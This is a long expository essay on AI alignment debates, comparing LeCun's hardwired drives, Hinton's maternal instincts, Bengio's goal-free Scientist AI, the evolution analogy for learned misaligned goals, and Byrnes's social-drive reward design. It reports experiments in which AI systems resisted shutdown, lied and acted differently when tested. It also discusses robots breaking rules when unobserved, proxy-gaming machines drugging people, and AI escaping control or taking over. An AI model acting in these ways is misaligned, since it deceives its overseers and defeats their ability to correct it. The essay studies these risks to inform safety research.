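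The same access could help people who want a machine to do harm. LeCun also argues that companies should release powerful models openly, so that no small group of firms controls everyone's information. Anyone who downloads a model and can edit its drives could remove its aversion to human pain. A stranger would find it hard to remove a person's conscience, for the same reason that it is hard to improve one by editing. LeCun again answers that well-behaved systems would defeat badly behaved ones, so his confidence depends on who has the stronger machines as well as on what drives those machines have.

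LeCun told TIME in 2023 that designing guardrails is easier than people think because it resembles designing laws. But laws leave room for judgement. On the podcast, LeCun said that rules sometimes have bad side effects and that people must be able to break them when they obviously shouldn't apply. A machine that cannot break its guardrails can make an exception only if its designers foresaw it. For example, a robot forbidden to use a knife near people could not cut a seat belt to free someone from a burning car.

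LeCun expects engineers to find such problems gradually. He compares the process to the development of airliners, which took decades of refinement to become very safe. TIME's editors added a note that thousands of passengers died along the way. Gradual refinement works if people survive the early failures and can still correct the design. LeCun thinks both conditions will hold, because he expects capable machines to arrive step by step. In LeCun and Manyika (2026), *Learning Abstractions*, he still expected people to be in charge. He compared future AI systems to a staff of research assistants who might be better scientists than the people directing them, and said that "we will still be their boss".

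### Hinton's maternal instincts

Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped to found modern machine learning, doubts that people can stay in control of superintelligent machines. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he said that keeping them submissive was "not going to work", because they would be much smarter than people and would find ways round any controls. He expected any capable agent to develop the subgoals of staying alive and gaining more control. He proposed building "maternal instincts" into machines, so that they would care about people even after they became more powerful. He said that the only model we have of a more intelligent being controlled by a less intelligent one is a mother and her baby. Egan reports in *The 'godfather of AI' reveals the only way humanity can survive superintelligent* that Hinton did not know how to build such instincts but thought it vital that researchers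 try.

LeCun answered on LinkedIn that Hinton was "basically proposing a simplified version" of LeCun's own idea, objective-driven AI. Crest Africa reports that LeCun named two main hardwired objectives, submission to humans and empathy, and added simpler ones such as "don't run people over". He suggested that the drive to care for one's own young might also explain, as a side effect, why humans and many other animals look after helpless creatures of other species. If so, a drive to care can extend beyond the group it evolved for, as Hinton's proposal requires if a machine is to mother a human. However, AI designers would have to produce deliberately what may have arisen in animals as a side effect.

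Both men want machines to have a built-in concern for people. They disagree about submission, which LeCun wants and Hinton rejects. BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI that it's our* describes a later talk in which Hinton urged technology leaders to stop thinking of superintelligent AI as an executive assistant and to make it a mother instead.

A baby controls its mother only in a narrow sense. It can cry until she feeds it, but if it reaches for a kitchen knife, she takes the knife away. It can't direct, correct or stop her, so a machine built on Hinton's model could be kind without being controllable. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who heads World Labs, objected that nobody should have to give up human dignity, and called for AI that preserves human agency. Emmett Shear, who runs the AI company Softmax, preferred to build cooperative relationships between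 people and machines.

LeCun's two drives, submission and empathy, raise a different problem because they can conflict. If a robot's owner orders it to lock an elderly relative in a bedroom, submission favours obeying and empathy favours refusing. A robot that always obeys will carry out a cruel owner's orders, but a robot that refuses puts its own judgement above a human's. The designers have to decide which drive takes priority in which situations.

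Hinton and LeCun also differ on what would keep a good drive in place. Hinton said that most caring machines would not want to lose their maternal instinct, because they would not want people to die. LeCun would build the drive into the hardware or code and let engineers change it. The desire Hinton describes could give a machine a reason to resist correction. A machine that protected people too zealously, for instance by never letting them drive, might expect more deaths if engineers weakened its instinct.

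### Machines with goals or without them

Bengio would avoid the problem by building machines without goals. At the AI Impact Summit in Delhi in February 2026, he described controlled experiments in which AI systems tried to resist shutdown, lied to achieve their goals, and behaved differently when they knew people were testing them. According to Aktagon's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), he proposed a "Scientist AI" that would understand and predict the world without having intentions. Its predictions, like the laws of physics, would not depend on their consequences, and people would decide what to do with them.

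Suppose someone asks an AI whether a bank will fail within a month. An AI that wanted its forecasts to come true might predict failure because the forecast would frighten customers into withdrawing their money. The Scientist AI should have no preference between the outcomes, so it would have no reason to frighten customers.

In *Introducing LawZero*, which presents his research organisation, Bengio compares the system to a "selfless idealized and platonic scientist" and contrasts it with an actor trained to imitate or please people. The system would have a world model that generates theories to explain what it observes, and a second part that uses them to answer questions. Both parts would track their uncertainty. In a 2025 talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, he proposed using such systems to monitor machines that do act and serve as guardrails for them.

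LeCun rejected the premise in a post reproduced in *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom*. He wrote, "I don't think any system can do anything useful without an objective." He wanted machines that "can do nothing else but fulfilling the goals we give them" and that must, by construction, obey their guardrails. He agreed with Bengio that LLMs are unsafe. But Bengio worries that training gives them hidden goals, including some absorbed from human writing, while LeCun thinks they are unsafe because they have no objectives and merely imitate the people who wrote their training text.

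Part of this disagreement is about the meaning of "objective". LeCun explains in his conversation with Manyika that developers train LLMs to predict text and then to produce answers that people rate highly. His point is that a pure LLM doesn't search for the answer that best meets a goal when someone asks it a question. The Scientist AI would likewise have a training objective, to predict accurately, but it would not try to bring about any particular outcome. LeCun's own design has a similar part, a world model that predicts results without ranking them.

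In practice, the two designs differ in who chooses the action. In the kitchen example, LeCun's robot would choose its own route, while a person using a Scientist AI could ask how likely each route is to end in a collision and then choose one. A person can't make such choices many times a second, which is one reason to use Bengio's system as a check on other machines. It might block any movement with more than a 2% chance of hurting someone. People would still have to define "hurting" and set the limit, so they would face some of the same design problems as LeCun. Bengio hopes that a predictor without the goal of fetching the cup would have no incentive to underestimate the risk. That depends on training a system that really has no goals, which is as much an engineering promise as LeCun's guardrails.

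## The reply: human drives did not keep people aimed at reproduction

LeCun's critics draw the opposite lesson from human nature. People still have the drives for sex, sweetness, status and love that once helped spread their genes, but many now use contraception, drink diet cola and work for promotions instead of raising more children. The critics say that if drives that evolved over such a long time could miss their target this widely, so could drives that engineers write.

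The argument is older than LeCun's design. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made it in a 2007 essay, *Thou Art Godshatter*. He pointed out that people have no instinctive revulsion at condoms, and that nobody had an explicit concept of genetic fitness before the twentieth century. He and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, made the argument a central part of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

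### Why selection produced proxies

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, gave the argument a technical form. They describe an outer process, such as natural selection or the training of a neural network, that searches for systems with high scores on some measure. Sometimes the system it finds also searches. A brain, for example, compares possible plans and picks the one that best serves the brain's own goal. In a simplified form,

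θ\* = argmax_θ E[O_base(π_θ)], where π_θ = argmax_π E[O_mesa(π | θ)]

Here *θ* stands for the genes, or for the adjustable numbers in a network, and *π_θ* is the behaviour they lead to. *O_base* is the outer measure, which for evolution is fitness, and *O_mesa* is the inner goal. *E* means the expected value, and "argmax" means the choice that makes that value largest. The outer process picks *θ* by how well the behaviour scores on *O_base*. It doesn't compare *O_mesa* with *O_base*, so it can select any inner goal that led to high scores in past conditions.

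Their example is an agent trained to reach the doors in a set of mazes where every door happens to be red. It might have learned to seek doors or to seek red things, and its score would be perfect either way. The difference would show only in a maze with blue doors and some red objects that aren't doors.

Proxies also save much thinking. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later. Pain makes this calculation unnecessary. Early humans also could not discover genes from what they could see and touch, so selection would have had to build knowledge of DNA into the brain for them to pursue spreading their genes directly.

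Hubinger and colleagues don't rely much on the comparison with evolution. They call it an "evocative analogy" that they don't expect to survive intense scrutiny, and to some extent an existence proof. It shows that a search process can produce a mind whose goals differ from the measure used to select it, but not how often this happens.

### Why intelligence did not bring people back to the target

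People now understand evolution, so they could in principle pursue reproductive fitness on purpose. Soares argues in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022) that we could have predicted they wouldn't. Apes eat because they are hungry and mate because it feels good, and they can't reason about genes. Humans can, but they still eat and have sex for the same reasons, and they would fight anyone who tried to replace their enjoyment of food with calculations about fitness. Soares adds that clever people are often eager to make their beliefs more accurate, but not to stop liking good meals for their own sake.

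Yudkowsky's explanation in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022) is that experience corrects false beliefs but doesn't correct goals in the same way. A hunter who wrongly believes that deer come to the river at noon goes home hungry and can notice the mistake. A couple who want sex without children get what they want from contraception, so nothing prompts them to change their goal. Soares and Yudkowsky conclude that a system's abilities will carry over to new situations better than the goals its makers tried to give it. Soares expects that at some point the abilities will suddenly start to work far outside the conditions of training while the goals will not, and he calls this a "sharp left turn".

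Yudkowsky writes that the invention of farming did not break the link between human motives and fitness, but that modern technology, including contraception, did so very quickly compared with natural selection. A machine's motives might likewise seem sound through years of progress and then all fail at once. However, Jacob Cannell notes that something like the condom has existed for at least 5,000 years and that many premodern peoples knew herbal methods of contraception. Contraception itself was therefore not new, though cheap and reliable contraception may have been.

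This part of the evidence also gives LeCun some support. People still feel hunger, lust and a taste for sweetness after learning where these drives come from. If designers could write a drive that measured exactly what they wanted, the human case would be some reason to expect a clever machine to keep it. Critics answer that the designers will end up with a proxy for what they want.

### The case against hardwired drives

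LeCun's robot is meant to get a lower cost when people nearby feel joy, but it would have to infer their joy from something it can measure, such as smiles and cheerful voices. These are proxies for people's well-being, which is what its designers care about.

As long as the robot can do little more than fetch cups and tell jokes, a smile is good evidence that it has helped. A more intelligent robot would have more options, including some that nobody thought of when testing the drive. Much as people invented calorie-free sweeteners, the robot might discover a drug that keeps people smiling. It would then be following its drive exactly but defeating the drive's purpose. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) gives a similar example from the book, in which an AI learns to seek human approval and then drugs people so that they express happiness.

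The book adds that the results would be hard to foresee. Someone who knew only that selection favoured animals that found energy would hardly have predicted sucralose, which provides none, or the peacock's tail, which makes the bird easier for predators to see and slows its escape. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares said that the gap between what people liked and what was good for them was small until technology produced foods such as Oreos and Doritos.

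The robot with the drug is a specification failure, whereas Hubinger and Yudkowsky mostly use evolution to illustrate a learning failure. LeCun would write the drives himself. Hubinger and colleagues accept that specifying the goal of a hand-built planner could prevent some learning failures, but they warn that a learned prediction of the goal, which LeCun's critic would supply, could still be wrong in unfamiliar situations. Researchers also dispute how far the comparison with evolution applies to designed machines, and *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a 2025 review, finds reasons for both reassurance and concern.

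The argument gives weaker support for claims about how many proxies fail and how badly. Pain still keeps people's hands out of fires, and thirst still makes them drink. Contraception and sweeteners show that people can satisfy some evolved drives without achieving what those drives evolved to promote, so a designer can't assume that a drive will keep working because it worked in testing. These examples don't show that every drive will fail, or that a failure must be a disaster.

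### What the birth figures show

The world's total fertility rate was about 5.3 in 1963, according to StatisticsTimes' *Demographics of World*. This rate is the number of children an average woman would have over her lifetime at that year's birth rates. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* gives a rate of 3.31 for 1990 and 2.25 for 2024.

The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick concluded in August 2026 that global fertility had probably fallen below replacement for the first time in history. Replacement is the rate at which each generation has just enough children to replace itself. According to IntelliNews' *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* (2026), the economists put it at about 2.20 children per woman for the whole world, higher than the usual 2.1, because more people die young in poor countries. In its central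 projection, the UN expects the world to fall below replacement two decades from now.

In 2021, women had an average of seven children in Chad, four in sub-Saharan Africa as a whole, and fewer than 1.1 in South Korea and Serbia (BioEdge, 2026). The European Union's rate was 1.34 in 2024, the lowest since the series began in 2001 (The Brussels Times, *EU fertility falls to historic low, exposing decades-long population challenge*, 2026). Europeans could afford to feed and provide medical care for far more children than people in Chad can, but they have about a fifth as many. If people turned wealth into descendants, one would expect the opposite. However, this only compares countries, and rich people within a country might still have more children than their poorer neighbours.

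The United States had 53.1 births per 1,000 women aged 15 to 44 in 2025, a record low and 23% below the 2007 rate. In PhillyVoice's *U.S. fertility rate dropped to another record low in 2025* (2026), the epidemiologist Alison Gemmill links the decline to women's better control over reproduction, which has made unintended pregnancy less common. The teenage birth rate has fallen by more than 70% since 2007, according to Anews' *US fertility rate fell to record low in 2025, extending long-term decline* (2026). Nearly half of American women are childless at 30, compared with 18% in the 1970s. Contraception is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since demographers have been puzzled by the long decline and suspect several social and economic causes.

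A low birth rate doesn't by itself prove that people neglect their fitness. A couple who have eight children and lose five leave fewer descendants than a couple who have four and lose none. But in rich countries nearly every child survives, so having only one child is hard to explain as a way of leaving more descendants.

Sperm banks are better evidence, because donating takes a man little effort and could give him many children. *A lot of people want kids*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that the banks pay the donors. If men cared about reproductive fitness above all, they would pay the banks. People compete much harder for promotions and places at famous universities than to donate sperm, and most of history's tyrants did not try to use their power to have thousands of children.

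### Eight billion people

Cannell, in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023), argues that humans are an evolutionary success. There are now about 8.3 billion humans, which by his estimate is more than 10,000 times what one would expect of a typical great ape species. He argues that selection did not need to make each person think about fitness, because a mixture of drives worked better. He adds that some people do plan for descendants, such as nobles who cared about their bloodlines. If intelligence usually led species to stop reproducing, he would also expect to find ruins left by intelligent species that died out this way, but nobody has found any.

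The absence of ruins is weak evidence. Humans are the only species known to have developed advanced technology, so there is no record of how such species usually fare. The population figure is much stronger evidence, because it shows that human drives kept the species alive and growing through farming, cities and industry.

Critics replied under Cannell's post that he was counting the wrong thing, because natural selection favours genes that increase their share of the population, whatever happens to the total. For example, in a group of 1,000 animals that reproduce without mating, 100 might carry a gene that helps its carriers but harms the whole group. If each carrier leaves 0.97 offspring on average and each of the others leaves 0.87, the next generation has 97 carriers and 783 others. There are fewer copies of the gene than before, but its share has risen from 10% to 11%. Selection would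 go on spreading it while the group shrank towards extinction. By this standard, people who choose to have one child when they could raise five are failing, however many humans there are.

Cannell answered that this standard gives absurd results. A gene that reduced a species from a million members to ten would get a perfect score if all ten carried it. He said his case didn't depend on the exact measure, as long as humans didn't fail by it. A critic objected that no search can ever fail if you define its aim afterward as whatever it produced. The two sides continued the argument in *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, a dialogue from October 2023.

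*Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* rejects the question, arguing that fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait, so nothing was ever aiming at it. One reply to that post accepts most of its account of evolution and agrees that calling fitness the "objective" is sloppy shorthand, but still considers natural selection a reasonable analogy for a machine that learns the wrong goal. This seems right, because a process with no aims of its own can still select for one thing and produce a mind that wants another.

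Katja Grace suggests a broader measure in *Have we really forsaken natural selection* (2023). In the widest sense, selection favours whatever keeps existing, and humans may do very well at that, perhaps spreading to other galaxies. Some readers replied that this was group selection, since genes can spread while driving their group to extinction. Another pointed out that survival is useful for almost any goal, so it is unsurprising that humans are good at it. This last reply matters most for machines, because a robot might also protect and copy itself whatever its goals were. Its makers would hardly call that a success if it had stopped looking after people.

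### Wanting children

The most natural objection to the claim that human motives are no longer directed at reproduction is that many people want children very much. Recent American figures partly fit this objection. Mann (2026), in *U.S. birth rate drops to record low*, reports that births are rising among women over 30 even as the overall rate falls, which suggests that many women are postponing children rather than deciding against having them.

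Yudkowsky and Soares reply that wanting children is different from wanting to spread genes. They imagine a treatment that replaces all the DNA in a child's cells with other molecular machinery, makes the child immune to every illness and leaves its personality unchanged. They expect that most parents would be delighted once the treatment had proved safe. It would be a catastrophe for genetic fitness, because the child would no longer carry its parents' genes. Parents might react differently, but the example separates having children from passing on genes, which have always gone together.

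Natural selection might also bring human drives back in line with reproduction. If some people inherit a stronger wish for children, and now act on it while others use contraception, their genes should become more common. Suppose a tenth of people have this wish and average three children, while everyone else averages 1.8. If children always took after their parents, the first group would grow relative to the second by a factor of 3 ÷ 1.8, or about 1.67, in each generation. After five generations, or roughly 150 years, it would make up 59% of the population.

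Several people made this argument in the discussion of Cannell's post, though without measuring how strongly selection now favours the wish. Real children resemble their parents much less closely, so the change would take longer. One sceptic thought that groups with large families differ from others mainly in culture, which outsiders can influence, and that societies change too fast for genes to keep up. Even if selection does restore the link, it will replace the people who lacked the wish with the descendants of people who had it, without correcting anyone's existing motives.

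### Two claims about fitness and goodness

Soares has asked people on both sides to keep two claims apart. The first is that humans don't maximise their genetic fitness and regularly give up some of it for other things. The second is that if an AI cared about goodness only in the way humans care about fitness, the future would not be very good.

Evidence has largely settled the first claim, that people do not try to maximise fitness. Birth rates and sperm banks both count against the idea that they do. Soares also asks readers to imagine being offered a reasoning system that would serve their fitness better, in exchange for their enjoyment of beautiful scenery. Most people would refuse without first working out how many more grandchildren they might have. Soares concedes that no small change to human psychology would raise fitness dramatically, because selection would probably have produced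 it already. Cannell's figures don't contradict the first claim either, since a species can multiply without any of its members trying to maximise anything.

Birth rates can't settle the second claim, because it is about what a powerful machine would do. On their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares predict that such a machine would eventually invent something that is to friendliness what contraception is to fitness. The invention would satisfy the machine's version of kindness while giving people nothing they wanted. They don't think a little genuine concern would help much, because a machine that cared slightly about people might keep a few of them on a small reserve and use everything else for its own purposes.

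Human behaviour towards children could support a more hopeful guess. Most people look after the children they have, even though they have many other interests. If a machine cared about living people as parents care about their children, its other goals might not matter so much. The critics would answer that parents love the child, which is the proxy, and would give up the genes. In the machine's case, people's actual welfare corresponds to the genes, so the right comparison is with how parents treat their genes rather than their children.

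The right comparison depends on what the machine actually cares about and how much power it has to find substitutes. Cannell expects many machines with different goals, whose small concerns for people would add up, and he concedes that his analogy fails if a single machine suddenly takes over. Others point out that evolution did make people kind and cooperative, and suggest that these traits might be all a machine needs. Soares regards that as a third question, about where human kindness comes from and whether anyone could recreate it.

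## A third view: human drives are the right model, but nobody knows how to code them

Steve Byrnes has been puzzling since 2019 over where human kindness comes from and whether anyone could recreate it. He agrees with LeCun that the brain is a learner steered by hardwired drives, and both expect future machines to work similarly. But he doesn't think such machines will be safe just because people choose their drives. Since his 2023 criticism of LeCun's paper, he has argued that nobody knows which drives to choose.

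### Why kind people are a reason for hope

Some people are kind, and their motives grew out of hardwired drives. So at least one set of drives can make an intelligent agent care about others, given a human body and upbringing. *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes's December 2025 guide, calls human social instincts an apparent "existence proof". His July 2026 *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* adds that if people are capable of bringing about a good future, sufficiently human-like machines probably are too, and that if people aren't, the outlook is bad whatever anyone builds.

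Good sets of drives may be rare, even though one exists. Byrnes expects most reward functions, which compute an agent's reward, to produce a capable machine that is indifferent to people. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (2025), he gives the example of an engineer who secretly watches a robot and presses a reward button whenever it follows the rules. The robot is rewarded only when the engineer sees it follow the rules, so it could learn to break them when nobody is looking. A penalty for lying has the same flaw, because programmers can penalise only the lies they catch.

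Parents also punish only the lies they catch, yet many adults feel bad about lies that nobody will ever discover. Byrnes thinks this is because a person's own thoughts can trigger rewards and punishments, whereas reward functions in AI research almost always depend on outward behaviour. No machine of the kind he fears exists yet, so his claim about most reward functions is a judgement based on examples like these. He also limits the claim to machines that learn mainly from rewards. LLMs pick up some of the human concern for approval by copying human writing, and he takes no position on whether they will keep it as they become more powerful.

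### How genes could point at a thought

Genes can build a crude face detector, but they can't specify which brain cells will come to represent "my flatmate is worried about an exam", because each brain learns that idea from experience. Cognitive scientists call this the symbol grounding problem. Byrnes proposes a solution in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), starting with the simpler case of spiders.

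The brainstem contains a crude detector for skittering shapes, which sets off a feeling of alarm. Other cells learn to predict the alarm from whatever the person is thinking. Eventually the thought of a spider sets off the alarm, so someone told there is a spider behind them feels alarmed before turning round. Genes supply the detector, the alarm and the predictor, and the brain learns which of its cells represent spiders.

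*Social drives 1* (2025) explains why the predictor must be able to trigger real rewards and punishments. If a spider felt bad only while people could see it, they could feel better by closing their eyes, and would learn that they don't need to avoid a spider they can't see.

Other people's feelings are harder, because nobody can see them directly. Suppose Nadia comes home and finds her flatmate Tom distressed the night before an exam. On Byrnes's account, her brain goes through these steps:

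1. Over the years, a predictor in Nadia's brain has learned to link her idea of distress with the signals that occur when she is distressed herself.
2. When she sees Tom, hardwired detectors for faces and voices switch on a signal that means roughly "I am thinking about a person".
3. For a fraction of a second, that signal turns her attention away from her own body. Tom looks distressed, so her idea of distress becomes active even though she is calm.
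4. The predictor responds to the idea as usual and sends the signal for distress. Because the "person" signal is on, a hardwired circuit responds to this as Tom's distress and not hers.

The predictor stops learning during these moments. Otherwise it would gradually learn that Tom's distress doesn't come with any of Nadia's own, and the link would fade.

The genes therefore don't need to specify anything about Tom or exams. They only have to connect two signals, one for thinking about a person and one for a feeling, to a reward. In simplified form, Byrnes's circuit computes

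reward = importance × friendliness × apparent pleasure

Importance is how much seems to be at stake in the encounter, and Byrnes links it to a brief jump in bodily arousal. Friendliness is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy. Apparent pleasure is negative if the other person seems distressed. With invented values of 2 for importance, 1 for friendliness and −3 for Tom's apparent pleasure, Nadia's reward is 2 × 1 × −3 = −6. If Tom were an enemy, with a friendliness of −1, her reward would be +6 and she would enjoy his distress.

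### Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward

Byrnes sorts the circuit's rewards into four kinds, depending on whether the other person is a friend or an enemy and whether that person is thinking about you.

| | They are thinking about something else | They are thinking about you |
|---|---|---|
| **Friend** | Sympathy Reward: you want them to be happy | Approval Reward: you want them to be pleased with you |
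| **Enemy** | Schadenfreude Reward: you want them to suffer | Provocation Reward: you want to pick a fight |

One circuit can produce both concern and a wish for approval because people react especially strongly to eye contact. Someone who is looking at you is usually thinking about you, so their feelings at that moment are often about you.

Sympathy Reward makes Tom's distress unpleasant for Nadia and his relief pleasant, so she comes to want him to be calm. She might help him revise, but she could also go to her room and think about something else, or slip a tranquilliser into his tea. Byrnes fears that a very powerful machine with only Sympathy Reward would likewise drug everyone, for instance with heroin drips.

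Approval Reward makes her feel good when Tom looks up and thanks her, so she also comes to want him to be pleased with her. Imagining how angry he would be about the tranquilliser feels bad, even if he would never find out. Over time she may take pride in being a good friend, and help even when nobody would blame her for leaving. But she may also tell Tom that a wrong answer is right so that he will like her. In *Social drives 2* (2025), Byrnes traces helpfulness and respect for social norms to Approval Reward, as well as flattery, blame-avoidance and status-seeking.

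LeCun's robot would also find praise rewarding. But if its cost registered only spoken praise, that cost would work like the engineer's button, and the robot would have a reason to get praise by any means. Approval Reward instead depends on what the agent believes another person feels or would feel. To copy it, programmers would need a reward function that responds to the machine's thoughts about people, and Byrnes says they don't yet know how to write one.

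### What neuroscience supports and disputes

Byrnes is very confident that the brain has innate detectors and predictors of this kind, and fairly confident about the steps involving attention. He calls his accounts of particular social instincts speculative and "oversimplified at best".

Animal research supports the general picture. Asterisk describes how Catherine Dulac's lab at Harvard identified circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant and drive mice to seek company. Young songbirds learn by comparing their own singing with a memory of an older bird's song. Their dopamine cells, which carry reward signals, respond to how closely each note matches that memory, but the error signals are suppressed when the bird sings to a mate. So a brain can compute rewards from something it has learned and change them with the social setting. Neither finding shows that compassion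 works the way Byrnes proposes.

Experiments on rats come closer. Byrnes cites one in which rats freed a trapped rat only if they felt friendly towards it. He admits a simpler mechanism could explain this, such as an inborn liking for the squeak of a happy rat. He can only guess where the "person" signal is, and as far as he knows, nobody has found the cells that would mark others as friends or enemies.

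Researchers also disagree about the framework. Some neuroscientists reject the idea that the brain learns from a reward function, though Byrnes says much of this dispute is about how broadly to define reinforcement learning, or learning from rewards. Emotion Researcher's *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations* describes a dedicated set of mental mechanisms for picking up norms, following them and punishing people who break them, whereas Byrnes derives all three behaviors from Approval Reward. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* is closer to his view. It argues that approval and disapproval have worked as reward and punishment since early in human history, although that could be true without the particular circuit Byrnes proposes.

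A reader of *Social drives 2* doubted that Approval Reward could explain why people punish harmless offences, such as wearing unfashionable clothes. Punishing someone wins approval only if onlookers already think it shows that the punisher values the norm. Byrnes replied that people first get angry with anyone who makes their lives worse, and onlookers learn from this that anger shows what a person values. People can then win approval by getting angry at someone who breaks a norm their friends admire. The reader found this plausible.

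Another reader asked about envy of a friend and guilt over something nobody will discover. Byrnes attributed envy to frustrated craving, and guilt partly to a lingering gut feeling that someone might find out. The reader objected that he seemed to be "adding more gears" and suggested experiments. Byrnes answered that he could easily explain almost any psychology experiment of this kind, whatever the result. This is a serious weakness, because a theory that fits either result gains no support from either. He hopes for better evidence from detailed maps of the brain's wiring.

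The theory is also still changing. In June 2026 Byrnes added a note to an older essay, *Valence & Liking / Admiring*, saying that very little of it still seemed worth reading.

### A call for a new field

In December 2025 Byrnes proposed a remedy in *We need a field of Reward Function Design*. He wrote that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning will probably spend a few paragraphs on what the reward should be and the rest on how to maximise it. A tiny change to the reward can transform what a machine does. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself board games, learned to win because it received +1 for winning and −1 for losing, and with the signs swapped it would become excellent at losing.

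He found the same gap in neuroscience related to AI, where most researchers study how the brain learns from rewards and very few study how the hypothalamus and brainstem produce them. He wants researchers in the new field to work out how human drives lead to compassion, and to look for reward functions that would do the same in machines. They might find that none exist, which he thinks would also be worth knowing. He calls LeCun's treatment of the problem "cursory and flawed", but credits LeCun with having a proposal at all.

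The field would have to do more than list good motives. A commenter on *Reward Function Design* points out that learning could still fail even if the reward were written perfectly.

### What Byrnes would copy and what he would leave out

The July 2026 notes describe a scenario in which someone has discovered how the brain's cortex produces intelligence, rival groups are close behind, and the programmers ask Byrnes which reward function to use. He advises against copying human instincts "slavishly". Those instincts normally operate in a human body, in a human culture and at human speed, so the same drives might produce different behaviour in a machine. Some of the instincts are also undesirable in people.

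He would keep versions of Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward and leave out Schadenfreude Reward and Provocation Reward, for example by making the friendliness value always positive. A machine wouldn't need spite to stand up to a bully, because sympathy for the victim would be enough. He sees no use for drives such as lust, loneliness, play or the wish to be feared. He also sees no need for a separate drive to love, which he thinks would involve much the same engineering as the two rewards he would keep.

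However, a machine without spite could fail to recognise it in people, if it recognises others' feelings by using its own. Byrnes suggests that designers may have to include a little spite, perhaps only during training. One commenter doubted that friendly and hostile drives could be separated, arguing that the same processes are likely to produce both.

Status-seeking is harder to remove. Byrnes doesn't want it in a machine, but he thinks it comes from Approval Reward, which he wants to keep. He therefore tries to influence what the machine would be proud of. A person might become a proud wine expert because their friends admire wine experts, or because they love wine and so come to admire others who know about it. Byrnes worries that a machine that started from other people's approval would learn to look honest before it learned to be honest. He would instead give it a strong dislike of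 confusion and a delight in understanding, hoping it would come to admire people who explain things truthfully and take pride in doing the same. He thinks he became scrupulous about honesty this way himself, but one person's introspection is weak evidence for how to design a machine.

Byrnes calls the result a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd". Its job would be to work out how to protect the world from dangerous AI and to tell people what it found, including things they didn't want to hear. This is very different from LeCun's drive to submit. Byrnes judged that a machine that simply helps people with whatever they are doing would be worse, because it would tend to tell them what they wanted to hear. But he writes that if his preferred machine cared too much about the future, it would try to escape human control and solve the problem itself.

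A commenter preferred a proposal by William MacAskill and Elliott Thornley to make machines averse to risk, so that they would accept a small, certain payment instead of gambling on seizing power. Byrnes replied that such a machine would also have a reason to give pleasing advice that people were sure to accept, instead of honest advice they might reject. The commenter agreed this was a flaw, but thought the proposal could still work if people let the machines act without approving each plan. Byrnes answered that the machines could then take what they wanted without risk.

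Byrnes writes that he hates his plan and expects it to fail, but that every alternative he can think of seems worse. He gives no numerical odds for it. Even if the machine were honest and right, people might not believe it. He thinks the scenario in his notes would probably end in human extinction.

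## Does the evolution comparison apply to designed machines?

Evolved drives can stop serving reproduction, as contraception shows, and they can also lead people to care about one another. What each fact implies for a machine depends on what in nature we compare with its designers, and the two sides often make different comparisons.

| Mapping | In the place of the designers or their built-in cost | In the place of the finished machine | What the human case suggests |
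|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution mapping | Natural selection, as the designer | A human being | Drives that once served the designer's purpose can stop serving it |
| Lifetime mapping | The reward circuits that genes build in the brain, as the built-in cost | The values an adult ends up with | Fixed drives can produce fairly dependable values, including concern for others |

The evolution mapping counts against hardwired drives, but the lifetime mapping is more favourable to them. A toddler who enjoys company and hates being left alone usually grows into an adult who values friends, which is roughly what one would expect from the reward circuits.

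Both mappings can be right, because they describe successive steps. Selection produced the reward circuits, and the circuits then shape what each person learns to value. The lifetime mapping therefore starts with good circuits already in place, but engineers have to write the drives and also make sure learning turns them into the right aims.

David Ackley and Michael Littman simulated both steps in 1991. Their creatures lived in a simple virtual world with food, obstacles and carnivores. Each creature had an action network, which controlled its movements, and an evaluation network, which rated how good its situation was. Simulated genes fixed the evaluation network for life, and its ratings trained the action network. Most ratings were bad in the early generations, and a creature that rated carnivores highly would learn to run at them. The ratings became good enough for learning to help only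 after many generations of selection. LeCun's intrinsic cost has the same role as the evaluation network, so a robot with a badly written cost could likewise get worse as it learned.

### Evolution could not supervise a lifetime

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, argues that we can learn almost nothing about machines from the comparison with evolution. Selection changes the mix of genes only from one generation to the next. By his rough estimate, a brain that makes two updates a second for 20 years goes through about 1.2 billion learning steps between generations, and evolution cannot intervene in any of them. It cannot correct a teenager who is learning the wrong lesson, or withdraw a reward that followed the wrong act. AI developers, by contrast, choose the training data and the rewards, and can stop the training when something goes wrong.

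Pope also rejects the idea that evolution trained humans on the savannah and then released them into cities. Everyone alive today has learned from their own surroundings since infancy, using reward circuits similar to those of our ancestors. Comparing modern adults with our ancestors therefore compares two separately trained systems, and doesn't show how one trained system behaves when its surroundings change.

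Pope says that to repeat evolution's failure, developers would have to build a learner whose rewards were not defined in terms of what people want, then give it billions of times more learning than the process that designed it, and leave it unsupervised. He thinks no sensible developer would do this.

Pope accepts that AI might improve very quickly, by helping with AI research or by seeking out its own training data. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that these are the same mechanisms he credits for humanity's rapid rise, in which each generation built on what the last had learned. A reply in the discussion of that response argues that sharing some causes is not enough. Evolution and AI development both obey the laws of physics, for instance, but their causes fit together differently, so the outcome of one is a poor guide to the other.

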